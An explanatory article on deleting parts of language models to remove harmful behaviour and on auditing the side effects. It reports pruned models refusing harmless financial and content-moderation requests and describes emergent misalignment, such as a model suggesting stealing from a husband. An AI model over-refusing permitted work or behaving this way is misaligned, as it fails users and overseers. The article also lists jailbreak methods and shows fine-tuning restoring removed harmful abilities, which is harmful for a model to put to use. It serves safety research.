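# Side effects of fixing AI safety problems by deleting parts of a model, and how to audit them

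## What gets deleted and what can break

Component deletion means removing or disabling parts of a trained language model to change its behaviour. For instance, a developer who wants a model to stop writing malware can look for the parts of the network that contribute most to malware and delete them, leaving the rest alone. A part may be a single number among billions or an entire layer. The target behaviour is the one the developer wants to remove, and collateral damage is any unwanted change to the model's other behaviour. Collateral damage is a constant risk because one part of a network usually contributes to many behaviours.

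### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector works as a running total. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture in terms of this running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

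Each layer adds to the total twice, first through its attention heads and then through a feed-forward block. An attention head compares the current token's vector with those of earlier tokens, takes a weighted mix of them and adds a transformed version of the mix to the total. This is how information from a name can reach a pronoun three sentences later. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Each of its thousands of neurons responds to a pattern in the vector with a number, called its activation, which sets how much of the neuron's own fixed vector is added to the total. After the last layer, a matrix converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

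Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and attention heads and neurons are made of them. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 series, has about 8 billion weights. Each of its 32 layers has 32 attention heads and 14,336 feed-forward neurons, for a total of 1,024 heads and about 459,000 neurons.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts. In these models, a layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The mixture-of-experts models in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) have 128 experts per layer and use 8 per token. A later model in the series, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 256 per layer, plus one that every token passes through. According to *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), 30 of that model's 40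 layers also replace standard attention with a different mechanism, so a method written for standard attention heads applies to only the other 10.

A transformer can still run after a part is deleted because its parts add their outputs to a running total. Deleting an attention head removes one term from that total, and the model still produces an answer, whereas deleting a function from ordinary software would probably crash the program. But every layer after the deleted head computes from the altered total.

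### Deletion by size, from one weight to a whole layer

At the smallest scale, a developer sets individual weights to zero. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) collect harmful answers from a jailbroken model. A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. They estimate how much each weight contributes to the harmful answers and to a set of ordinary requests and answers, then zero the weights that rank high only for the harmful answers. The zeros go into the saved model, so the change is permanent. Orgad and colleagues compare this to lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer what a brain region does from what a patient can no longer do after losing it.

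Pruning means removing weights or larger structures from a trained model. Engineers mostly do it to make models smaller and faster, rather than to fix safety problems. For either purpose, the examples used to decide which parts to remove are the scoring data. Papers often call them "calibration data", but they are unrelated to confidence calibration, a property of models discussed below.

The next larger unit that can be deleted is a neuron. Zeroing all the weights into and out of a neuron deletes it permanently. Forcing its activation to zero while the model runs has the same effect temporarily and leaves the saved weights unchanged. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this second kind, which finds the neurons most responsible for reproducing private information and masks their activations.

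An intervention on a part's output is called an ablation. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs, which keeps the running total closer to what later layers normally receive. An ablation can also scale down the output without removing it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices involved in an ablation, including the kind of component, the replacement value and the token positions where the replacement happens. "Ablating a head" may therefore refer to rather different procedures in different papers.

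Researchers often ablate attention heads at run time, and zeroing a head's output weights makes the change permanent. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) instead ablate individual connections between components, so that one later head stops receiving a given head's output while all the others still get it. They do this because a single head may serve several purposes, and cutting one connection can leave its other functions intact.

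Experts are already separate components, so a developer doesn't have to work out the boundaries of the part to delete. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, add new experts to an existing model by copying those that hazardous text activates more often than general text does. During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, and the model processes general text without them. The developer then deletes the copies and their router entries, uses a light round of conventional unlearning on any hazardous knowledge that remains, and publishes the result. Authorised users get a full version that keeps the extra experts. Earlier methods with the same aim (gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM) confine chosen knowledge to a removable part while the model first learns it, so they require training from scratch. *MASCing* (2026) instead masks experts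 to configure a model's safety behaviour for a particular deployment, without permanently removing them.

Whole layers are the largest pieces that get deleted. When a model skips a layer, the vector passes to the next layer unchanged. Most layer skipping is meant to save computation, and the designs differ in when they choose which layers to skip. The method in *BUDDY* (2026) chooses them for each input and revises the choice as the model generates text. *A rigor-matched audit of periodic-step layer skipping for efficient llm inference* (2026) contrasts LayerRoute, which attaches a small gate to every layer and decides input by input, with LayerDrop, which removes one fixed set of layers for every input. A gate is easy to switch off again, while developers can permanently delete a fixed set of layers from the saved model.

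The permanence of a deletion mostly affects who can undo it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply a temporary ablation for some users or requests and lift it for others. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the ablation, and only deletions made in the weights file remain in effect. A temporary ablation causes just as much collateral damage while it is active, because a neuron held at zero has the same effect on the output as a deleted neuron.

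### Where unlearning fits

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. Privacy rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prompted most of the early work on it. If a person withdraws consent for the use of their data, the ideal outcome is the model that the developer would have got by training without it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the word "unlearning" should apply only when the updated model is (approximately) indistinguishable from one retrained on the remaining data. They would give anything else another name, such as suppression or editing. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, but they call the privacy case "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour based on some examples of it.

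Safety fixes are nearly always of the second kind. The developer has a forget set, which is a few hundred or a few thousand examples of, say, help with building weapons, and wants to remove all such help, including answers unlike any of the examples. A retain set holds examples on which the model's behavior should not change.

Most unlearning methods don't delete any part of the model. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, making the model less likely to produce that text. Representation misdirection pushes the model's internal vectors for hazardous text towards random noise. With task vectors, the developer trains a copy of the model on the unwanted material, works out how its weights changed, and subtracts that change from the original. Barez and colleagues list seven families of method and describe masking neurons in only one, model editing. Lizzo and Heck (2026)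 treat pruning as a separate subject in *Unlearning in LLMs*, arguing that it compresses models and does not target particular knowledge. That is a fair description of ordinary pruning, but pruning with a forget set does target particular knowledge.

All these methods are meant to remove one thing from a model and keep the rest, but it can be unclear what that one thing includes. Yoon and colleagues ask what it would mean for a model to forget Stephen King. It could mean forgetting his biography, the plots of his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. A model that can no longer discuss the films has suffered collateral damage if the developer meant to remove only the quotations, but it has worked as intended if the developer meant to remove everything. Someone therefore has to define what should be removed before anyone can measure the damage.

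### Why delete instead of retrain

The cleanest way to remove an unwanted behaviour would be to retrain the model without the data that produced it. Lizzo and Heck consider this computationally infeasible in most cases for models with billions of parameters. It would also work only if the developer could find every relevant document in the training data, which is doubtful for a behaviour as diffuse as manipulation.

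Ordinary further training, or fine-tuning, costs far less but depends on examples, and good examples of bad behaviour can be expensive to collect. Li and colleagues warn that a model has so many adjustable weights that it can memorise a small set of bad examples and learn to fail only on those. Their own method leaves much less room for memorising because it only chooses which connections to cut, out of 11,611 in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They also argue that ablation only ever reduces the information available to the model, so it is unlikely to produce a new way of reasoning, whereas fine-tuning might reorganise the model's computation. However, a method that can only cut connections cannot repair the damage when it cuts the wrong ones.

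Deletion might also remove the ability behind a behaviour, which safety training often leaves in place, as jailbreaks demonstrate. This would not work if every ability were spread evenly across the network, but *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that as few as five attention heads out of more than a thousand can be critical to a model's mathematical ability.

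Selective pruning was an early attempt to turn these reasons into a method for language models. Nicholas Pochinkov posted a long report on it, dated March 2023 on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors AI-safety forums, and presented a workshop paper with Nandi Schoots, *Dissecting Large Language Models*, later that year. In the full account, *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), Pochinkov and Schoots measure how active each neuron is on a forget set and on a retain set, then prune the neurons with the highest ratio of forget-set to retain-set activity. They prune a small fraction at a time and remeasure after each step, because another part of a model sometimes takes over the function of a deleted one. They mainly tested the method on the ability to write computer code, a powerful skill that is fairly harmless to experiment with, and ran the experiments on a single consumer graphics card. A follow-up,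 *Modularity in Transformers* (2024), applied selective pruning to the language model Mistral 7B and to an image model.

Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesised that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. The obvious check is relearning, or whether the behaviour returns after a little further training, but they didn't test this because retraining large models was too costly. They acknowledged that the method needs a dataset that neatly captures the unwanted ability, and that often no such dataset exists. The method also depends on separability, meaning how far the target behaviour can be reduced before other abilities decline too, and this varied between models.

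### Four places to look for damage

Deleting parts of a model can damage its general capabilities, such as reasoning, factual knowledge, following instructions and writing code. A model that has lost its knowledge of malware might still chat fluently but make arithmetic mistakes when asked to split a restaurant bill five ways.

Confidence calibration is how well a model's stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model claims to be 95% sure of each train time it gives, but only 70% of them are correct. A traveller who relies on that confidence will miss trains. Calibration can get worse while accuracy stays the same, so a test that measures only accuracy won't detect the change.

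Deleting parts of a model can cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. For example, it might decline to tell a parent which cleaning products are dangerous to mix because the question mentions poisonous gas. The same edit might also weaken refusals that should stay, so that the model produces a forged doctor's note it used to refuse to write.

Robustness is whether good behaviour survives a change of circumstances. For example, a model that gives the right cooking time for a chicken may give a wrong one when the question contains two typos. Robustness also includes resistance to jailbreaks and to relearning what was deleted. Relearning matters because many people who download a model train it further for their own purposes.

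Standard evaluations of unlearning detect some of these side effects better than others. Barez and colleagues call the requirement that harmless abilities stay unaffected "locality", and the tests they name for it measure language modelling, instruction following and knowledge of the world. An instruction-following test will catch some over-refusal, but none of the three is designed to detect an overconfident model. Barez and colleagues also describe damage that is easy to overlook because it affects safety itself. A model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to notice those flaws in code a user asks it to check.

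## Why deleting one part changes other behaviour

To choose which parts to delete, a developer needs an estimate of what each part does. Deleting each weight in turn and rerunning the model would measure this directly, but a model with 8 billion weights would need 8 billion runs. Most methods therefore use calculus to estimate every weight's individual effect at once. This takes less compute because it ignores some effects of deletion, and some of those effects damage behaviour the developer meant to keep.

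### Weight times gradient

The estimate starts from a loss, which measures how badly a model does on an example. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a particular answer, so an unlikely answer has a high loss. The gradient g of a weight is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. One forward and one backward pass through the model produce g for every weight.

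Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w. If the slope stayed constant along the way, then:

change in loss ≈ −w × g

The product w × g is a first-order importance score, meaning it uses only the slope. Orgad and colleagues compute it on harmful answers and keep its sign. Suppose a weight of 0.2 has a gradient of −0.05 on an answer containing malware. Its score is −0.01, so zeroing it should raise the loss by about 0.01 and make that answer slightly less likely. Weights with negative scores therefore support the harmful answer, and Orgad and colleagues never prune weights with positive scores, which suppress it. They average the scores over all the examples, so a weight that helps with half of the harmful answers and hinders the other half equally scores zero and stays in the model.

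For ordinary requests, the method ignores the sign of a weight's effect, because a weight that strongly affects ordinary answers in either direction is risky to remove. It deletes the weights in the top fraction q for harmful answers, except those also in the top fraction p for ordinary ones, so a weight that matters for both malware and everyday Python is kept.

Raising p protects more abilities but leaves more of the harmful behaviour in place. Orgad and colleagues choose both fractions using held-out examples. No setting protects these abilities completely, because a weight just below the cut-off still matters a little for ordinary requests, and a fix may delete tens of thousands of such weights together.

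### Curvature and interactions

The slope usually changes as a weight moves towards zero, and it can also change when other weights move. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, an early paper on pruning, added second-order terms to account for this. For two weights that change by d₁ and d₂:

change in loss ≈ g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + ½h₁₁d₁² + ½h₂₂d₂² + h₁₂d₁d₂

Here the curvatures h₁₁ and h₂₂ measure how quickly each weight's slope changes as that weight moves. The last term is the interaction, and h₁₂ measures how much moving one weight changes the slope of the other. The full table of h values is the Hessian.

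If a model's loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² and both weights are 0.5, the loss is zero. Both gradients are also zero, so both first-order scores are zero, which would suggest that deleting either weight leaves the loss unchanged. But deleting one weight raises the loss to (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. Deleting both raises it to (0 − 1)² = 1, which is more than the 0.5 obtained by adding the effects of the two single deletions.

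The second-order terms explain the gap. Every h in this example is 2. Deleting one weight raises the loss by ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25, which is correct. Deleting both raises it by 0.25 twice, plus an interaction of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, for a total of 1. A developer who tested each deletion separately and added the results would predict an increase of 0.5, half the actual amount.

Zero gradients can arise beyond this example because training pushes the average gradient towards zero on the kind of text a model learns from. A first-order score can therefore be least informative about abilities the model has learned well, which the retain set is often meant to protect. The gradient is less likely to be zero on a narrow set of harmful answers, because training minimised the loss over a much larger and different collection of text.

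Le Cun and colleagues assumed that training had finished and ignored interactions between weights, which gave each weight an importance score of hw²/2. They tested the score on a network of 2,578 weights that read handwritten digits. The predicted damage matched the real damage until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%. After that the real damage was greater, partly because of the ignored interactions. Including them was impractical even then, because the Hessian of a 2,600-weight network has about 6.5 million entries, and that of a model with 8 billion weights would have about 64 quintillion.

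Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, reported that interactions were as large as the other terms in every problem they had examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. In the two-weight example, it would delete w₁ and raise w₂ to 1, which brings the loss back to zero. Safety fixes that only set weights to zero do not make this adjustment. Hassibi and Stork also trained a nine-weight network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each time they repeated the training, Optimal Brain Surgeon found a weight that was safe to delete. Optimal Brain Damage and deleting the smallest weight sometimes picked a wrong one, and in the case they analysed, further training could not repair the network.

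### Units that serve several features

Interactions arise partly from how networks store information. A feature is a property of the text that a network represents internally, such as "written in French" or "mentions a date". Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and letting the features overlap. This is called superposition.

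Suppose two neurons carry three features. Feature A is the pair of activations (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), which form three evenly spaced arrows of equal length. A developer deletes the first neuron to remove A. A disappears, but B shrinks to (0, 0.87) and C to (0, −0.87). Each is still easy to detect by itself, so separate tests of B and C would pass. But in a text that contains both, they now cancel to (0, 0), so the network can't detect either.

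Real models show similar interference. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues (2025) on neurons that store relations, such as the one between a company and its founder. Some neurons served several relations, and switching off the neurons for one relation could damage the model's knowledge of others. The set difference spares a shared part only if the retain set covers its other uses.

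### Single weights that cripple a model

In extreme cases, a model's overall performance can depend heavily on one weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero, and the model's average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70% to 35%. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from under 6 to over 1,200. When they kept that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, accuracy fell by less than one point.

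Yu and colleagues call these numbers super weights and found between one and six in each model they examined, usually in the feed-forward block of an early layer. In Llama-7B, the super weight produces one very large activation, which stays in the running total through all the later layers. Deleting the weight sharply raises the probability of common filler tokens such as "the" and ",". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81% probability, but after the deletion its top prediction was "the", at 9%. Restoring the activation recovered only about 42% of the lost quality, so the weight must also act in other ways.

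A weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the published super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. Zeroing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect. A standard test can also understate the damage, because a model that can no longer write a sentence may still rank four given answers fairly well. In their OLMo-7B results, perplexity rose from under 10 to about 42,000, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73% to 61%.

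Mixture-of-experts models have a larger version of the same weakness. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), pruning a handful of experts made Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 produce repetitive text and lose their ability to reason. Pruning three ordinary experts raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

### Self-repair

A deletion can also do less than expected, because later parts of a model may compensate for the missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this on 1,209 factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They measured how much each attention layer directly added to the predicted token's score, then ablated the layer and measured how far the score fell. If later layers did not compensate, the score should fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, since later layers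 also lose an input they might need, but for most layers and prompts it fell by less.

Two kinds of compensation explained the difference. Another attention layer later in the model often increased its contribution. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally reduce the leading token's score, reduced it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

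*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) also found self-repair when single attention heads were ablated on general text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied a great deal from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so ablating a useful head improved the model's prediction.

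Perhaps 30% of this repair came from rescaling. Before computing token scores, a transformer divides its running total by a number proportional to the total's length. Removing a head usually makes the total shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. If they grow by 2% and the correct token's score was 15, the score gains 0.3 from rescaling alone, which offsets most of the 0.5 the head had supplied.

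Self-repair makes testing components one at a time unreliable. Suppose one head does a task and a second does it only when the first is missing. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant, but deleting both removes the ability. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because ablating it has little effect. Self-repair can also restore part of the behaviour that a safety fix was meant to remove.

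Neighbouring layers depend on each other even in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing the contribution often made the next layer add in the direction of what was removed. Skipping a layer in such a model therefore also removes its corrections, so what it would have cancelled stays in the running total of layer outputs. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so a deletion study on GPT-2 may miss this kind of damage.

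### Zero, mean and scaled ablation

Patrawala and colleagues caution that their most extreme interventions put the model in states that never occur in training or normal use. Zero ablation has the same problem. Suppose a head's output in some direction is always between 2.9 and 3.1. Later layers have only worked with values near 3, so replacing the output with zero gives them an input far outside that range. The damage may then come from the unfamiliar input, and the information the head carried may have mattered very little.

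Mean ablation would replace the output with 3, which often disrupts the model less, but the mean can be an unusual value too. If a neuron's activation is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, its mean of 5 never occurs in normal use. The mean also depends on which texts the developer averages over. Researchers sometimes use a third option, resample ablation, which inserts the component's output from an unrelated text. The component does produce that value in normal use, but it may not fit the rest of the current sentence.

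The choice of ablation method can change a study's conclusion. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last layer of a small model, Pythia-160M, where only the division step could cause self-repair. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been helping. A researcher who tried only zero ablation might have concluded that the head was harmful.

The first-order estimate is usually more accurate for scaling a component down than for deleting it. Scaling down is a smaller change, and the second-order terms shrink with the square of the change. In the two-weight example, halving w₁ leaves a loss of 0.0625, a quarter of the loss from deleting it. But some of the target behaviour will probably survive too.

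### Necessary but not sufficient

If deleting a part makes a behaviour disappear, the part was necessary for that behaviour, at least on the inputs tested. It may not be enough to produce the behaviour by itself. Orgad and colleagues tested this by keeping only the weights they had identified for harmful answers and zeroing the rest, and the model collapsed. Producing a harmful answer also requires grammar, general knowledge and the other abilities used in ordinary writing.

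If deleting a part stops a behaviour, that alone is weak evidence that the part is specific to that behaviour. Zeroing Llama-7B's super weight would stop the model writing malware, because it would stop the model writing anything coherent. Calling some weights "the malware weights" requires evidence that the model keeps its other abilities without them, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well those abilities are tested.

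Important weights also depend on the rest of the model. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights in two OLMo models, between 100 and 8,192 weights, and froze the rest. Accuracy on the science test fell to about 25%, which is chance for four options. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised OLMo-1B's accuracy slightly. Retraining only the most important weights may therefore be a poor way to repair a bad edit.

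### Dependence on the scoring data

Importance scores are averages over the scoring data, so they measure how much a weight matters on those examples. If a weight matters only for chemistry and the data contain no chemistry, its score will be close to zero. A method that removes low-scoring weights may delete it, and the set difference won't exclude it from deletion.

Even chance differences between the text samples used to guide pruning can affect the pruned model's accuracy. In *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, Williams and Aletras (2023) drew ten random samples of 128 texts from the same web collection and used each to prune LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT. Much like Optimal Brain Surgeon, SparseGPT relies on the Hessian and adjusts the remaining weights. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another ranged from 52.7% to 61.7% across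 the samples. That test is small, so some of the spread may be noise, but accuracy on a larger reading-comprehension test also varied, from 66.4% to 73.0%.

Changing the subject of the data has a more predictable effect. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, pruned half the weights of Llama 3 8B with SparseGPT, using scoring data from four sources. Each specialised source best preserved its own subject:

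| Scoring data | Commonsense accuracy (%) | Maths accuracy (%) | Code accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 41.9 | 19.2 | 15.3 |
| Commonsense questions | 45.2 | 17.5 | 13.8 |
| Maths questions | 39.6 | 23.6 | 14.2 |
| Code questions | 39.0 | 16.8 | 19.3 |

A developer who scored with maths questions and tested only maths would choose the third row and miss the decline in commonsense reasoning. The length of the scoring texts also matters. He and colleagues found that maths performance after SparseGPT pruning dropped by about a quarter when the texts were short.

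Both studies removed half of the weights to save computation. A safety fix that removes one weight in 100,000 should cause much smaller changes in behaviour, but it can also damage abilities that the retain set doesn't cover. If the retain set contains only short English instructions, it can't be used to identify weights that matter only for long Japanese contracts, and testing the edited model on more short English instructions would not reveal their loss.

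## Experiments that delete weights and neurons to stop harmful output

Orgad and colleagues tested their pruning method on three safety-trained models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They deleted roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers under most jailbreaks, but they also responded more cautiously to some harmless requests.

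### Deleting one weight in 100,000

Orgad and colleagues built the scoring data for harmful answers from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Safety-trained models refuse most of these requests, so the researchers first disabled each model's refusals and recorded its answers. They used 412 requests to score the weights and another 100 to choose how many weights to delete. The retain set was 412 ordinary requests from a version of the Alpaca collection without safety-related requests, so it did little to protect the model's answers to harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

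The test used 150 requests from a different collection, covering malware, physical harm, privacy violations, adult content and hate speech. The StrongREJECT classifier scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or useless text) to 1 (willing and specific help).

The hardest test combined two jailbreaks. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. In refusal ablation, the attacker prunes the weights that make the model refuse. Under both, Llama scored 0.67 before the fix and 0.35 after. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B).

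Results were better on AdvBench requests, which resemble the scoring data. The harmfulness of the same double attack fell by 82% against Llama and by 95% and 91% against the two Qwen models, while accuracy on trivia questions dropped by no more than five points. The comparison isn't exact, because the AdvBench figures are the best results from many settings for a given loss of accuracy. But a developer who tests a fix only on requests like the scoring data will probably overestimate how well it works.

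Orgad and colleagues also ran several other attacks. The table gives harmfulness scores before and after pruning:

| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| Translation plus a role-play prompt | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
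| Request encoded in Base64 | not tested | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Suffix found by automated search | 0.281 → 0.002 | not tested | not tested |

The weakest result for Llama is in the third row, where the prompt opens with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers malicious questions. With 16 such exchanges, pruning had no visible effect. The pruned Llama scored 0.245 and the original 0.218, a difference small enough to be chance.

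Under prefilling alone, a pruned model usually broke off and refused. When it could no longer refuse, it often produced repetitive or incoherent text. One common measure counts every response without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, so it would count even a page of repeated letters.

### Were these the right weights?

Orgad and colleagues tested whether deleting any 80,000 weights would have had the same effect. They deleted random sets that took the same number of weights from each matrix, with nearly the same spread of weight sizes, and neither harmfulness nor benchmark scores changed.

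A second control kept the top-ranked weights and deleted a similar number from the next ranks. Harmfulness fell, but by less than after deleting the top-ranked weights, and the difference grew under stronger attacks. In Llama, deleting the next-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more. So the ranking helps identify which weights to delete, at least near the top.

Some of the same weights support several kinds of harm. After Orgad and colleagues deleted weights they had found using only malware requests, the models also produced less hate speech, adult content and advice on physical harm. Overlapping requests can't explain this, because the researchers removed them. When testing transfer from malware to privacy violations, for example, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. They ran these tests only when at least 50 examples remained for choosing which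 weights to delete, because deleting weights chosen with fewer examples often damaged the model's general abilities.

The weights pruned to stop harmful answers are spread through much of the network. In Llama, the smallest block of layers that reproduced the full effect was 16 out of 32, and in the Qwen models no block of up to half the layers was enough. Disabling refusal took pruning in only five to seven consecutive layers.

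### Damage to harmless requests

Orgad and colleagues ran 17 standard tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Most scores fell a little. Trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14B Qwen model. Average accuracy on a group of short reasoning and language tests fell from 63% to 58% in Llama and from 66% to 62% in Qwen.

Scores for instruction following fell most. Orgad and colleagues read the answers and found that the pruned models had become too cautious, which suggests that some of the deleted weights normally suppress refusal. Part of the drop therefore reflects over-refusal, and a developer who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that the models had become worse at understanding instructions.

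Financial advice was a more revealing test. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as ones about insider trading, so Orgad and colleagues suspected that harmless questions nearby might suffer. They generated a set of harmless questions and compared the answers:

| Model | Full answers (%) | Answers with an apology (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 86.4 → 12.1 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 70.1 |
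| Qwen 14B | 98.7 → 93.3 | 0 → 73.0 | 0 → 1.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 98.8 → 89.7 | 0 → 45.9 | 0 → 0.5 |

The pruned Llama would probably not help someone who asked how to start saving for retirement. The Qwen models mostly apologised and then answered anyway, which is irritating but much less serious. Because the same method damaged the models in different ways, results from one can't replace tests of another.

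The pruned models also refused requests that would help people prevent harm. On requests to explain why something is harmful, which a content moderator might make, the 14B Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 1% to 99%, and Llama's from 50% to 100%. When asked only whether a request was harmful, yes or no, Qwen refused 91% of the time and Llama 18%. Both had nearly always answered that question before pruning.

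Orgad and colleagues argue that the models keep their abilities despite these refusals. When they prefilled the opening words of an answer, the models could again explain and detect harm. On a five-point scale, the quality of the explanations fell slightly in Llama, from 4.6 to 4.2, and more in Qwen, from 5.0 to 3.9. "Largely intact" overstates how well detection survived, since Llama labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. A moderator who types an ordinary question, without prefilling, still gets a refusal.

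### Why harmful answers were separable

The same procedure failed to isolate factual knowledge. Orgad and colleagues scored the weights on 1,000 trivia questions and tried to remove the models' ability to answer them. As trivia accuracy fell, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion in all three models, so factual knowledge had low separability.

The researchers also couldn't remove only Llama's ability to detect harm. Its detection accuracy, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together and then collapsed. A method that worked for malware may not work for another unwanted behaviour.

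Safety training seems to make harmful answers more separable. With prefilling as the attack, and a budget of five points of trivia accuracy, pruning cut harmfulness by 92% in the safety-trained Llama but by only 48% in the version without instruction or safety training. OLMo-3-7B offers a closer look because its developers published copies from successive stages of training. The table shows how far pruning could cut harmfulness at each stage within the same budget:

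| Stage of training | Reduction with refusal in place (%) | Reduction with refusal disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 37.1 | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46.4 | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70.4 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| Preference training | 98.0 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 72.8 |

In models fine-tuned on example answers, most of the benefit of pruning came from extra refusals and disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal. Once models had also been through preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, pruning could impair their ability to write harmful answers as well as their willingness.

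This evidence about the cause is only suggestive, because each later copy has also had more training in general. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could separate the two explanations. Results from Mistral-7B-Instruct support their view. The model learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, and pruning it within the same budget, with refusal disabled, reduced its harmfulness by only 12%. Model size also matters. Harmful answers were inseparable in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, separable with considerable side effects at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

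If this pattern holds, pruning will work best on large models with thorough safety training and help least with small models that have none, which most need a fix.

### Recovery and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' harmful answers. Pruning had evidently impaired the models' ability to write these answers but left much of the underlying knowledge intact. Anyone who downloads a pruned model could do the same fine-tuning with little effort.

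The recovery was incomplete, though. When asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the original Llama gave a full technical specification after the same fine-tuning, while the pruned Llama gave only a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored these answers 0.95 and 0.81, which understates the difference. Another language model rated how useful the models' answers would be to a malicious person. The original models' median rating was 9 out of 10, and the pruned models' ratings were lower overall.

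Orgad and colleagues also used pruning to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, when a user complained about their husband, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice suggested stealing from him.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Each model then answered 1,000 more questions of the same kind, and the researchers used the answers to choose which weights to delete. They deleted those weights from the original model and repeated the fine-tuning. The pruned models learned the bad advice about as well as before but misbehaved much less on other subjects. In most cases, deleting weights found with one kind of advice also helped with another. One odd side effect was that pruning the 14B Qwen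 model with the sports data substantially reduced its coding scores.

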